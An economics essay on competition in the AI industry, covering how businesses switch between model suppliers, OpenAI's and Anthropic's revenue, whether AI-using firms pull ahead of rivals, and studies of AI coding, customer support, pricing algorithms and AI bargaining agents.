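Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft replies to customers' letters, and a rival of its supplier releases a better model. To switch, the bank has to agree a contract with the new supplier, check where that supplier stores the letters and who can read them, rewrite the instructions it had tuned to the old model, and test the results. If this takes four months, and first place on Epoch AI's index changes hands every seven weeks or so, the new model will probably have lost its lead before the bank starts using it. The bank may do better to ignore most changes of leader and review its supplier once a year.

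A long contract would slow the bank further, but many buyers of AI don't have one. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that many of Anthropic's customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time. Buyers seem to prefer short commitments. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester advises companies to resist long contracts. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that IT departments are avoiding long commitments to any model, and that several Wall Street banks want to offer their staff more than one model.

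Customers can stay with an AI product because it is built into their systems, even when no contract binds them. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is so deeply integrated into customers' systems for testing and releasing software that a better model would not displace it. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months and that switching costs last longer. The argument rests on judgement rather than measurement, and it fits complicated uses better than simple ones, such as the routine decisions that developers give to Jev.

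Habit keeps people using a familiar product even when the alternative is free. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues used mobile app data to find that 43.5 per cent of ChatGPT's monthly users opened it on a given day in December 2025, compared with 17 per cent for Google's Gemini and 19.5 per cent for Claude.

Trust can also matter more to customers than quality. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi lists how Anthropic retains data from its Fable model among the reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026.

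Finally, the leader may not have enough chips. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning that without enough computing power it might be unable to serve its customers properly. A firm in that position has to limit requests or raise prices, and either leaves some customers for its rivals to serve.

### Who gains when products are nearly equal

Suppose two laboratories sell coding assistants that an employer values equally, at 200 dollars a month per programmer, and each spends 40 dollars a month per programmer on chips. If one charges 100 dollars, the other can take its customers by charging 90, and the first can reply with 80. The price cuts stop at 40 dollars. The employer then keeps 160 dollars of value per programmer, and neither laboratory earns anything towards its research. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to push the price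 down to cost. The Princeton scholars Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect such competition to push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it.

A laboratory profits from an improvement only while its rivals lack it. Suppose one laboratory improves its assistant until the employer would pay 230 dollars. The other still can't charge less than 40 without losing money, so the leader can charge up to 70 before the employer prefers the alternative. The leader makes a profit of 30 dollars, the value of its lead, and the employer still keeps 160. If the follower catches up six months later, the price returns to 40 and the employer keeps 190.

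The leader can charge much more if nobody sells a close substitute. If the best alternative were worth only 80 dollars to the employer, the leader could charge up to 190. A shortage of chips also keeps prices up, since a laboratory that can't serve more customers has no reason to undercut its rival. Differences in taste have the same effect, because a programmer who prefers how one model writes code will pay extra for it.

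Prices have fallen, as the example predicts, but not as far. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research company Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from 17 dollars at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 per cent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September.

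Yet Anthropic kept more of each dollar of revenue, as its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Many customers evidently did not regard the cheap models as equivalent. On Vercel, which passes developers' requests to many models, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers therefore paid Anthropic at least roughly twice as much per unit of text as they paid its competitors on average.

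Models lose this premium quickly as they age. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, so a laboratory that stopped improving its models would soon have little to sell at a high price.

### How businesses choose models

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, examined these choices with data from two marketplaces. They collected the prices and daily use of several hundred models from OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly app developers, many at start-ups. Nearly half of the recent tokens there went to programming. They also had data on each firm's use of models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, between July 2023 and June 2025. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established than OpenRouter's, but Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models. Two of the four authors work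 at Microsoft and one at Amazon.

The price of a given level of ability fell quickly, and within two years a model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much. At any one time, however, more able models cost more. Across 152 models, each extra point on a benchmark index went with a price about 4 per cent higher, so a ten-point lead went with a price nearly 50 per cent higher. The average price customers paid per token barely changed during 2025, probably because they kept moving to better models instead of saving money.

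Open-weight models cost almost 90 per cent less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to only 45 per cent in August, and was back at 25 per cent by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss abilities that customers value, or that customers may value open models less for reasons such as privacy and weaker support.

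Most customers also do without the best model. In December 2025, 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on the index, while the best model scored above 0.7. Users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. Having the most capable model therefore gives a laboratory a strong advantage in some uses and almost none in others, and no single model led in every use.

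Popular models were quickly replaced. None of the ten leading models of December 2025 existed in February, but they accounted for about 30 per cent of use in September and about 60 per cent in December. The leading supplier also changed. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, and Google's passed 40 per cent by midyear.

But much of this movement was between models from the same supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost exactly as fast as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share soon after its release in August 2025, yet use of other models did not drop, so its growth seems to have come mainly from new demand. Customers on OpenRouter adopt new models fast, but a successful launch doesn't necessarily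 take usage away from rivals.

Demirer and colleagues also measured how customers respond to price. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so identical products sell at different prices on the same day. When a host cut its price by 1 per cent, customers used about 1.1 per cent more of its tokens. A host that cut its price by 10 per cent would sell about 12 per cent more tokens and earn only 1 per cent more revenue.

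That is a weak response for identical models, since one might expect nearly everyone to use the cheapest host. But hosts differ in speed and reliability, and the estimate covers day-to-day changes, while firms may take months to respond. It also provides little evidence about how readily customers would switch between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models differ.

Most firms rely mainly on one model. The share of Azure customers that used more than one in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of those firms still used a single model for more than 90 per cent of their usage. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were experimenting with the other models rather than depending on them.

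This could mean that firms are slow to leave, or that they pick one model and move everything when a better one appears. The Azure figures can't show which. They also leave out whatever a firm bought elsewhere, so a company that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use only one model.

### The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

Revenue includes customers who are slow to move to a better AI as well as those who move quickly. AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's run rate adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times. These figures are unaudited, and several come from unnamed sources.

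The table's figures up to August 2026 come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). For November, OpenAI's figure comes from the Journal, and Anthropic's comes from its latest filing, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's first two figures are approximate because they come from subtracting Anthropic's run rate from a combined total.

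| Unaudited run rate, billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About 6 | 1 | 86% |
| End of 2025 | About 21 | 9 | 70% |
| July–August 2026 | Over 40 | 65 | 38% |
| November 2026 | 50 | 81 | 38% |

Reported revenue shows the same reversal, with Anthropic going from second place to a large lead in about three months. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of 13.07 billion dollars, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic had 4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. OpenAI's revenue before the third quarter of 2026 can be worked out from growth rates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion*. OpenAI was probably still ahead in the first quarter, with about 5.7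 billion dollars against Anthropic's 4.7 billion. In the second quarter it had about 6.7 billion against 11.6 billion, and in the third 10 billion against 17 billion.

The two companies count revenue differently, which exaggerates that lead. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The difference may be large. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing 70 billion dollars. Later reports put it at about 50 billion and attributed the gap to partners' gross revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost of a financial blog. If that explanation is right, OpenAI's share in November would be about 46 per cent by Anthropic's method, rather than 38, but Anthropic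 would still have overtaken it.

OpenAI's revenue grew even as it lost the lead to Anthropic. Its run rate in November was about 2.4 times as high as at the end of 2025, although its share of the two firms' combined run rate had almost halved, because the combined run rate had more than quadrupled. Between the end of 2025 and August, the combined run rate rose by about 75 billion dollars, with about 56 billion going to Anthropic and about 19 billion to OpenAI. Anthropic could therefore have gained its lead without taking any of the money customers were already spending at OpenAI.

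Alder could grow only if Birch shrank, but in a fast-growing market every supplier can compete for new spending, so shares can change quickly even if existing customers stay. OpenAI's revenue would have been lower in November than at the end of 2025 only if its share of the pair's total had fallen below 16 per cent.

New spending can also come from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that customers who had spent 100 dollars as a group a year earlier now spent about 900, even after subtracting those who had left. A company's existing supplier is well placed to win its extra spending, so an early lead may last longer than the lack of contracts suggests.

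The mobile chatbot market followed a similar course. Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89 to about 79 per cent between May 2023 and December 2025, while its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. Those figures imply that its rivals' daily users rose from about 15 million to about 105 million. Cohen and colleagues also found that the whole market grew around each of the 15 launches they tracked, but they caution that this is only a correlation and that the measurement periods overlap.

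Revenue responds to the quality of new models. OpenAI's sales rose after it released GPT-6 in September 2026 and then stopped growing. Its run rate was 50 billion dollars at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its target for the quarter. The Journal's sources largely blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent in the third quarter, and thezvi links this to customers disliking several Claude Opus versions and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

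Spending moved much further on OpenRouter, where changing supplier is easy. According to Freedom Bunker's account of a chart in the Journal, OpenAI's share of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic models there rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent after the release of GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s. Across all their customers, OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue run rate was 38 per cent in both August and November. Spending by developers who switch quickly can shift by tens of percentage points in a few weeks while most spending stays with the same supplier.

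A rival can still get into trouble without losing revenue. OpenAI lost 10.9 billion dollars on its operations in the third quarter, more than it earned in revenue, and it has committed about 750 billion dollars to computing by the end of the decade. It made those commitments expecting rapid growth, so two months without growth did more damage than the figure of 50 billion suggests. OpenAI had already reduced the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation from 1.4 to 1.25 trillion dollars. It had more than 130 billion dollars on its balance sheet, enough for about three years of losses at that pace, though its spending will probably rise. If Anthropic's lead ever ruins OpenAI, it may do so by driving away investors before most customers leave.

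### The fall in software shares

Established software companies look more exposed, because their markets grow slowly and a new tool might replace their products outright. In February 2026, their shares fell after Anthropic released tools that investors feared would do some of the same work as those products.

A share price depends on the profits investors expect many years ahead, so it can fall sharply before any customer leaves. Suppose a company earns 100 million dollars a year and investors want a yearly return of 10 per cent. The company is worth 1 billion dollars if they expect the profit to last forever, but about 614 million if they expect it to stop after ten years. If investors moved from the first expectation to the second, the shares would fall by 39 per cent, even though investors would still expect the same profit for the next ten years.

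Revenue is a better test of whether customers are leaving, but a slow one. If the company sells three-year contracts, a third of its customers decide each year whether to renew. If the share who renew fell from 95 to 80 per cent, the company would lose only an extra 5 per cent of its customers in the first year, and a small price rise would hide the loss. So neither the fall in shares nor healthy revenue in the rest of 2026 can settle whether the investors are right. Renewals among customers whose contracts ended after February would be better evidence.

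Business software has been unusually well protected in the past. Narayanan and Kapur note that it has kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades because an extra copy costs nothing to make, customers find it hard to switch, and the product stays useful for many years.

AI threatens the second of these most directly. If an agent can port low-level code to another company's chips in three days, as Anthropic has claimed, agents may also be able to move a firm's payroll records to a new program. But the firm would still be responsible if the new program paid people the wrong amount. The established supplier can also rent the same models to improve its own product. AI probably makes it cheaper to leave a software supplier, though the share fall alone doesn't show that customers are leaving.

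### Lock-in or continued competition

Narayanan and Kapur think that AI laboratories will try to acquire the kind of protection from competition that software companies have had. The laboratories' models are now largely interchangeable, switching costs are low, and fixed costs are enormous. Railways, electricity companies, telephone networks and airlines were in a similar position, and most of the profit went to the businesses that used them. When telephone and internet companies laid too much fibre in the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and investors lost about 2 trillion dollars.

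Cloud computing escaped this fate, they argue, by making it hard for customers to leave. Cloud companies charge for moving data out, sell services that work only on their own systems, and give discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. Narayanan and Kapur expect the AI laboratories to do the same by building their systems into customers' operations and selling finished products as well as models.

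A spending commitment could strongly protect a laboratory from a better rival. Suppose a bank agrees to pay its present laboratory 80,000 dollars a month for a year, and three months later a rival offers a better model at the same price. The bank must still pay its present laboratory until the year ends, so it should switch before then only if the better model is worth at least 80,000 dollars a month more than its present one. The rival therefore needs a quality gap of 100 per cent, whereas a few per cent might have been enough without the commitment.

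Customers can anticipate lock-in. Hagiu and Wright assumed in their model of within-user learning that buyers who expect to lose bargaining power later demand a better price at the start. The companies that already avoid long contracts are behaving in much this way. A laboratory can still offer them discounts to lock them in, but the discounts reduce its current profits, and one with large losses may not be able to afford them.

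The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has found signs of both competition and concentration. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. The number of developers with a model offering the best quality for its price rose from two to eight in about three years, and models usually kept that position for only a few months.

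On the other side, the OECD points to concentration in the markets that AI developers depend on. Three companies had 74 per cent of the world's cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models. Several large firms own data centres, models and office software, so they can favour their own products. Security worries might also push customers towards these firms, because they can sell a model and its protection as a package. Customers also save less than falling prices per token suggest, since AI agents use far more tokens for each task.

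These findings are compatible because they concern different periods. The evidence on prices and changes of leader comes from the past two or three years, when customers had several good models to choose from. Control of chips and data centres would matter more if fewer laboratories could afford to build the next generation of models, or if a supplier gave its best models only to selected customers. Either change could harm competition even if it took longer than a few months.

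Narayanan and Kapur expect the laboratories to find durable profits mainly outside the model. The OECD lists self-improving AI among the features that could give one developer a lasting lead in models. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company is betting on that possibility. Its core plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. It expects payments for use to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future, so most of its income will depend on customers continuing to choose its models.

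## Whether firms that use AI have pulled away from the rest

Many of Anthropic's customers rent the same models as their competitors, so they can get ahead only by using those models sooner or better. Such a lead is hard to recognise because firms in the same industry were already very unequal long before any of them used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code).

### How unequal firms already were

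In *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (2004), the economist Chad Syverson used 1977 census data to measure how much American factories produced from a given amount of labour, machinery and materials. In the average narrowly defined industry, the factory at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the one at the 10th. The differences were smaller where customers could easily switch between producers, presumably because weak factories there lost their customers and closed.

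Productivity leads fade over years. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a review of the research, Syverson reported that a factory typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its advantage from one year to the next. At those rates it loses half its lead in 1.4 to 3.1 years.

High profits seldom last. Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli, in *Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2002), followed 6,772 firms in 40 industries over about 25 years and sorted them by profitability within each industry. Only about 5 per cent of the firms stayed in the top group for ten years or more, and less than half a per cent stayed there for 20.

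A 20 per cent productivity gap between rival firms was ordinary half a century ago, so a lead of that size by a firm that uses AI is weak evidence that AI put it ahead. Better evidence would be a gap that widened after one firm adopted AI, or a lead that grew within months.

### What executives report

In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, with help from three central banks, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 about AI at their firms. On average, 69 per cent of the firms used AI. Yet 89 per cent of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said it had not changed the number of employees.

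The average reported gain in productivity was 0.29 per cent over the three years, tiny compared with the differences Syverson found. However, an average can hide a few firms that did very well, especially in this survey. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted every rise above 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent, so a firm that had doubled its productivity would count the same as one that had gained 8 per cent.

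The same executives expected a larger gain over the next three years, averaging 1.4 per cent. About 60 per cent expected no effect, and 12 per cent expected a gain of more than 5 per cent. If both groups are right, the firms expecting the large gain will be more than 5 per cent ahead of those expecting none by about the end of 2028. That gap would matter to a firm with thin profits, but it would open slowly.

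In the British data, firms that were already large, productive and well-paying were more likely to use AI, and firms with older directors were less likely to. Firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were also more likely to use it, which may be because AI helped them or because well-run firms try new tools sooner. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore probably exaggerate the effect of AI.

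A later survey shows wider use without a matching rise in reported profits from AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. At companies with revenue above 1 billion dollars, 40 per cent of respondents said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22 per cent. Thirty-seven per cent of respondents credited AI with some contribution to operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

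McKinsey counts a company as a "high performer" if the respondent attributes at least 5 per cent of its operating profit to AI and describes the effect as significant. About 6 per cent qualified in each of the two years. If AI were letting more and more firms break away, this group would probably grow. But the share could also stay at 6 per cent while the same firms pulled further ahead each year, and the survey figures do not show whether the same companies qualified twice. Tinkoff and colleagues found that high performers redesign whole processes around AI instead of adding it to existing ones, though McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns.

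In the same survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Records from software development show one reason why such gains may not improve a company's results.

### More code, but few more releases

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually check before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's records on 802 developers. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

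By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how output changed over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

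Because of the extra code, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests checked by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share checked by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not have to undo changes more often. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The researchers did not measure releases or sales, so it is unclear whether the company gained on its competitors.

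Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked work through to the release of software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in the work of each developer who began using an AI tool with changes in the work of a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code; agents that write code while the developer works with them; and autonomous agents that carry out a task alone. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Commits are saved sets of changes, and releases are finished versions that a project makes available.

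| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer | All three generations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | About +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | About +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The gains shrink because somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and publish the result. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI's output can replace this human effort, is 0.25. If AI makes code 10 per cent cheaper relative to human effort, developers use only about 2.5 per cent more code for each hour of that effort. In the simplest version of their formula, with equal weight on code and human effort, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code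 raises it by 26 per cent. A company that doubles its code would therefore have most of the gain that a far better coding tool could bring, unless the new tool also took over some of the human work.

Customers may gain even less. The researchers also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of them in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data can't show which.

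The marketplaces don't include software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with AI coding tools. Such a company saves money without releasing anything, and its supplier loses a sale.

Whether a late adopter can catch up depends on why the gains grow. At the company with the target, the gain in pull requests was 51 per cent three months after adoption, 55 per cent after six and 99 per cent after nine. If developers improved through practice, a rival that started nine months later would stay behind for some time, but if better models improved the tools, the rival would get most of the benefit as soon as it subscribed.

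Because new models arrived while use was already rising steeply, He and colleagues could not separate these explanations. When they ran the same analysis as if a model had come out in August 2025, a month without a release, they found an effect as large as for the real releases. Demirer and colleagues found some evidence that better models are the explanation. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain stayed fairly flat for months and then rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 arrived. Among the earliest users of GitHub's autocomplete tool in 2022, when its model did not change, the gain did not grow. This suggests that a late start in using AI for programming is less of a disadvantage than the nine-month figures imply.

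Old software could put an established firm at a disadvantage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44 per cent in collections of code from 2022 or later. In older collections, the estimated increase was 12 per cent and not clearly different from zero. The newer code also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a young company would benefit more from the same tool than a rival that has to maintain 15-year-old programs.

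### Who gained in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software. The company gave them an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant suggested replies during each conversation, and the worker could use or ignore them.

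Workers with the assistant solved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled solved 34 per cent more, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

The reason is that the assistant's makers trained it on past conversations and gave extra weight to those of the company's best workers, so it tended to suggest what a good worker would have written. After they received it, weaker workers began to write more like their better colleagues. Their employer had spent years finding and training those colleagues, and the assistant immediately passed on part of what they knew.

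In this study the knowledge spread within one company, but a supplier that trained its assistant on conversations from many clients could spread it between companies. Suppose experienced workers solve three problems an hour and new ones solve two. If 80 per cent of workers are experienced at one call centre and 20 per cent at its rival, the averages are 2.8 and 2.2 problems an hour, a lead of 27 per cent. If both rent an assistant that makes new workers 34 per cent faster and does not help the others, the averages become 2.94 and 2.74, and the lead falls to 7 per cent.

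The better call centre could try to protect its lead by forbidding its AI supplier to use its conversations for other clients, but this would not help much if the supplier could learn equally good replies from another firm. A good way to calm an angry customer works almost anywhere, while knowledge of one company's products is useless to most others.

### Large firms first, then smaller ones

A shared tool narrows the gap between firms only after the weaker ones have it, and large firms usually adopt first. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, model how this affects market shares in the American economy. Firms in the model differ in productivity. To use AI, a firm must pay a fixed cost, which represents training staff, reorganising work and protecting data.

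Suppose using AI has a fixed cost of 1 million dollars a year for every insurer. A large insurer has running costs of 100 million, and its smaller rivals have 20 million each. If AI cuts running costs by 2 per cent, the large insurer saves 2 million and adopts it, while a small one would save only 400,000 and does not. If better AI cuts running costs by 4 per cent, a small insurer would still save only 800,000, so the large one has a 4 per cent cost advantage and can take customers from its rivals. At 6 per cent, a small insurer saves 1.2 million and adopts AI too. Every insurer can then serve an additional customer for 6 per cent less than before, and AI no longer lets the large one undercut the others.

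Improvements in AI therefore have two opposing effects on concentration. Large firms that already use AI cut their costs further and gain market share, while smaller firms that begin to use it win some of that share back. Concentration rises while few firms can afford AI, then falls once it is cheap enough for many smaller firms. With the researchers' settings, the sales share of the largest 10 per cent of firms peaks when about 15 per cent of firms use AI. A similar peak appears even if firms can improve the AI with their own data, which might be expected to favour large firms permanently.

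Firooz and colleagues expect further AI adoption to reduce concentration, because the American Census Bureau put adoption at about 18 per cent around the start of 2026, past the point where concentration peaks in their model. But the model's settings give an adoption rate of 15.2 per cent, almost exactly at that peak, so a small error could put the economy on the other side of it, where further adoption would increase concentration. Estimates of adoption also differ widely. Yotzov and colleagues found 78 per cent in the United States at about the same time, partly because they asked executives about a list of specific technologies.

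Data from one study of listed companies loosely fit the idea that firms that use AI have pulled away from the rest. The study measured AI use by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and compared changes in that share with changes in concentration across nearly 90 industries.

| Change that accompanied a one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI job advertisements | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
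|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| Markup of price over cost | About +5% | About +4% |

The link with concentration almost disappeared in the later period. These results are correlations, and the job advertisements show only which firms wanted AI specialists. A firm that rents a chatbot may not advertise for any. The paper is also an incomplete draft. Its model compares settled states of the economy and doesn't cover how long the move between them takes, so an insurer couldn't use it to predict whether smaller rivals will catch up in six months or in ten years.

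Unlike market share, the markup (how far a firm's price exceeds its cost) keeps rising in the model when cheaper or better AI leads firms to adopt it, because adopters don't pass on the whole saving to customers. Alder's markup would rise in the same way if it kept its price at 100 dollars after its back-office system cut its costs. Large users of AI could therefore become more profitable even while losing some customers to smaller adopters.

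### Races in trading and online prices

Automated trading systems have competed on speed for two decades. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied one such race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). A futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York both follow the same index of American shares. When one price moves slightly before the other, the first computer to buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one makes an almost riskless profit.

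The median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, because competing traders' systems had become much faster. The median profit per unit traded hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points, so firms still had reason to pay to be a few milliseconds faster. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, but microwave links were soon faster.

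In this market, a firm can win an entire trade with a tiny lead, but no single firm won every trade. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill examined similar races on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). The winner typically beat the loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. Ordinary trading firms had little chance, but the fastest few still competed with one another. Firms can buy faster connections, so speed was easier to copy than a secret trading strategy would have been.

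Online shops also compete on speed, but there the slower firm may prefer to stay slow. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Some could change their prices hourly, one did so daily, and others only weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones about 30 per cent more.

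A shop that changes its prices less often than its rival knows the rival will undercut whatever price it sets, so a low price gains it few customers. Suppose two shops sell packs of pills that cost them nothing, to keep the sums simple. Each sells 60 packs a day, minus 3 for every dollar in its own price and plus 2 for every dollar in its rival's. If both change prices equally often, both end up charging 15 dollars and earning 675 dollars a day. If one must set its price first and the other can respond, the results are as follows.

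| | Price | Packs sold | Daily earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shop | $17.14 | 40 | $686 |
| Fast shop | $15.71 | 47 | $741 |

The fast shop earns 8 per cent more than the slow one and has 54 per cent of the sales. But the slow shop also earns more than the 675 dollars it would get if both were equally fast. It therefore has no reason to buy faster software, even if it is cheap, and the fast shop's lead can last indefinitely. Customers pay more as a result, because both shops charge over 15 dollars. Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices in the market they studied by about 5 per cent.

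This lead lasts, but it is limited. The slower retailer loses some sales but stays in business, and is far from ruined within months. Firooz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jonathan Adams and three colleagues, which found that larger firms are more likely to use AI to set prices, and that firms adopting it tend to have faster growth and higher markups, especially if they are large. That fits the example, though firms that were already growing may have been more likely to buy the software.

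### When one side has the better bargaining agent

If firms let AI agents negotiate for them, a better agent could take money directly from a rival or a supplier. Anthropic tested this by setting up a small market for second-hand goods among its own staff. Claude agents wrote the advertisements, looked for buyers and haggled without consulting the people they represented. According to *Project Deal*, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods.

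Anthropic also ran a comparison that it did not mention to the participants at first. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the company ran four versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

People with Opus, the stronger model, got better prices. Enterprise DNA reports that the comparison covered 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the market. An Opus seller earned 2.68 dollars more on average, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less. The average price in the 186 deals was about 21.50 dollars, so the differences are roughly 11 to 12 per cent. AI Analyse reports that people with Opus also closed about two more deals each. The average price was 24.18 dollars when an Opus seller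 faced a Haiku buyer and 18.63 dollars when both sides used Opus, though the two groups of deals may not have involved the same goods.

These effects may not carry over to business. There is more room to haggle over a colleague's old snowboard, which has no established price, than over garden tools from a wholesaler with a price list and several competitors. Yet even a small advantage would matter to a firm with thin margins. If Alder pays suppliers 70 of its 95 dollars of costs per order, an agent that negotiated those prices down by 2 per cent would save 1.40 dollars per order and raise Alder's 5-dollar profit by 28 per cent.

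In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had different AI models bargain over consumer products and found that some consistently got better deals for their users than others. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable offers, so a firm could lose money through its own agent's mistakes as well as its opponent's skill.

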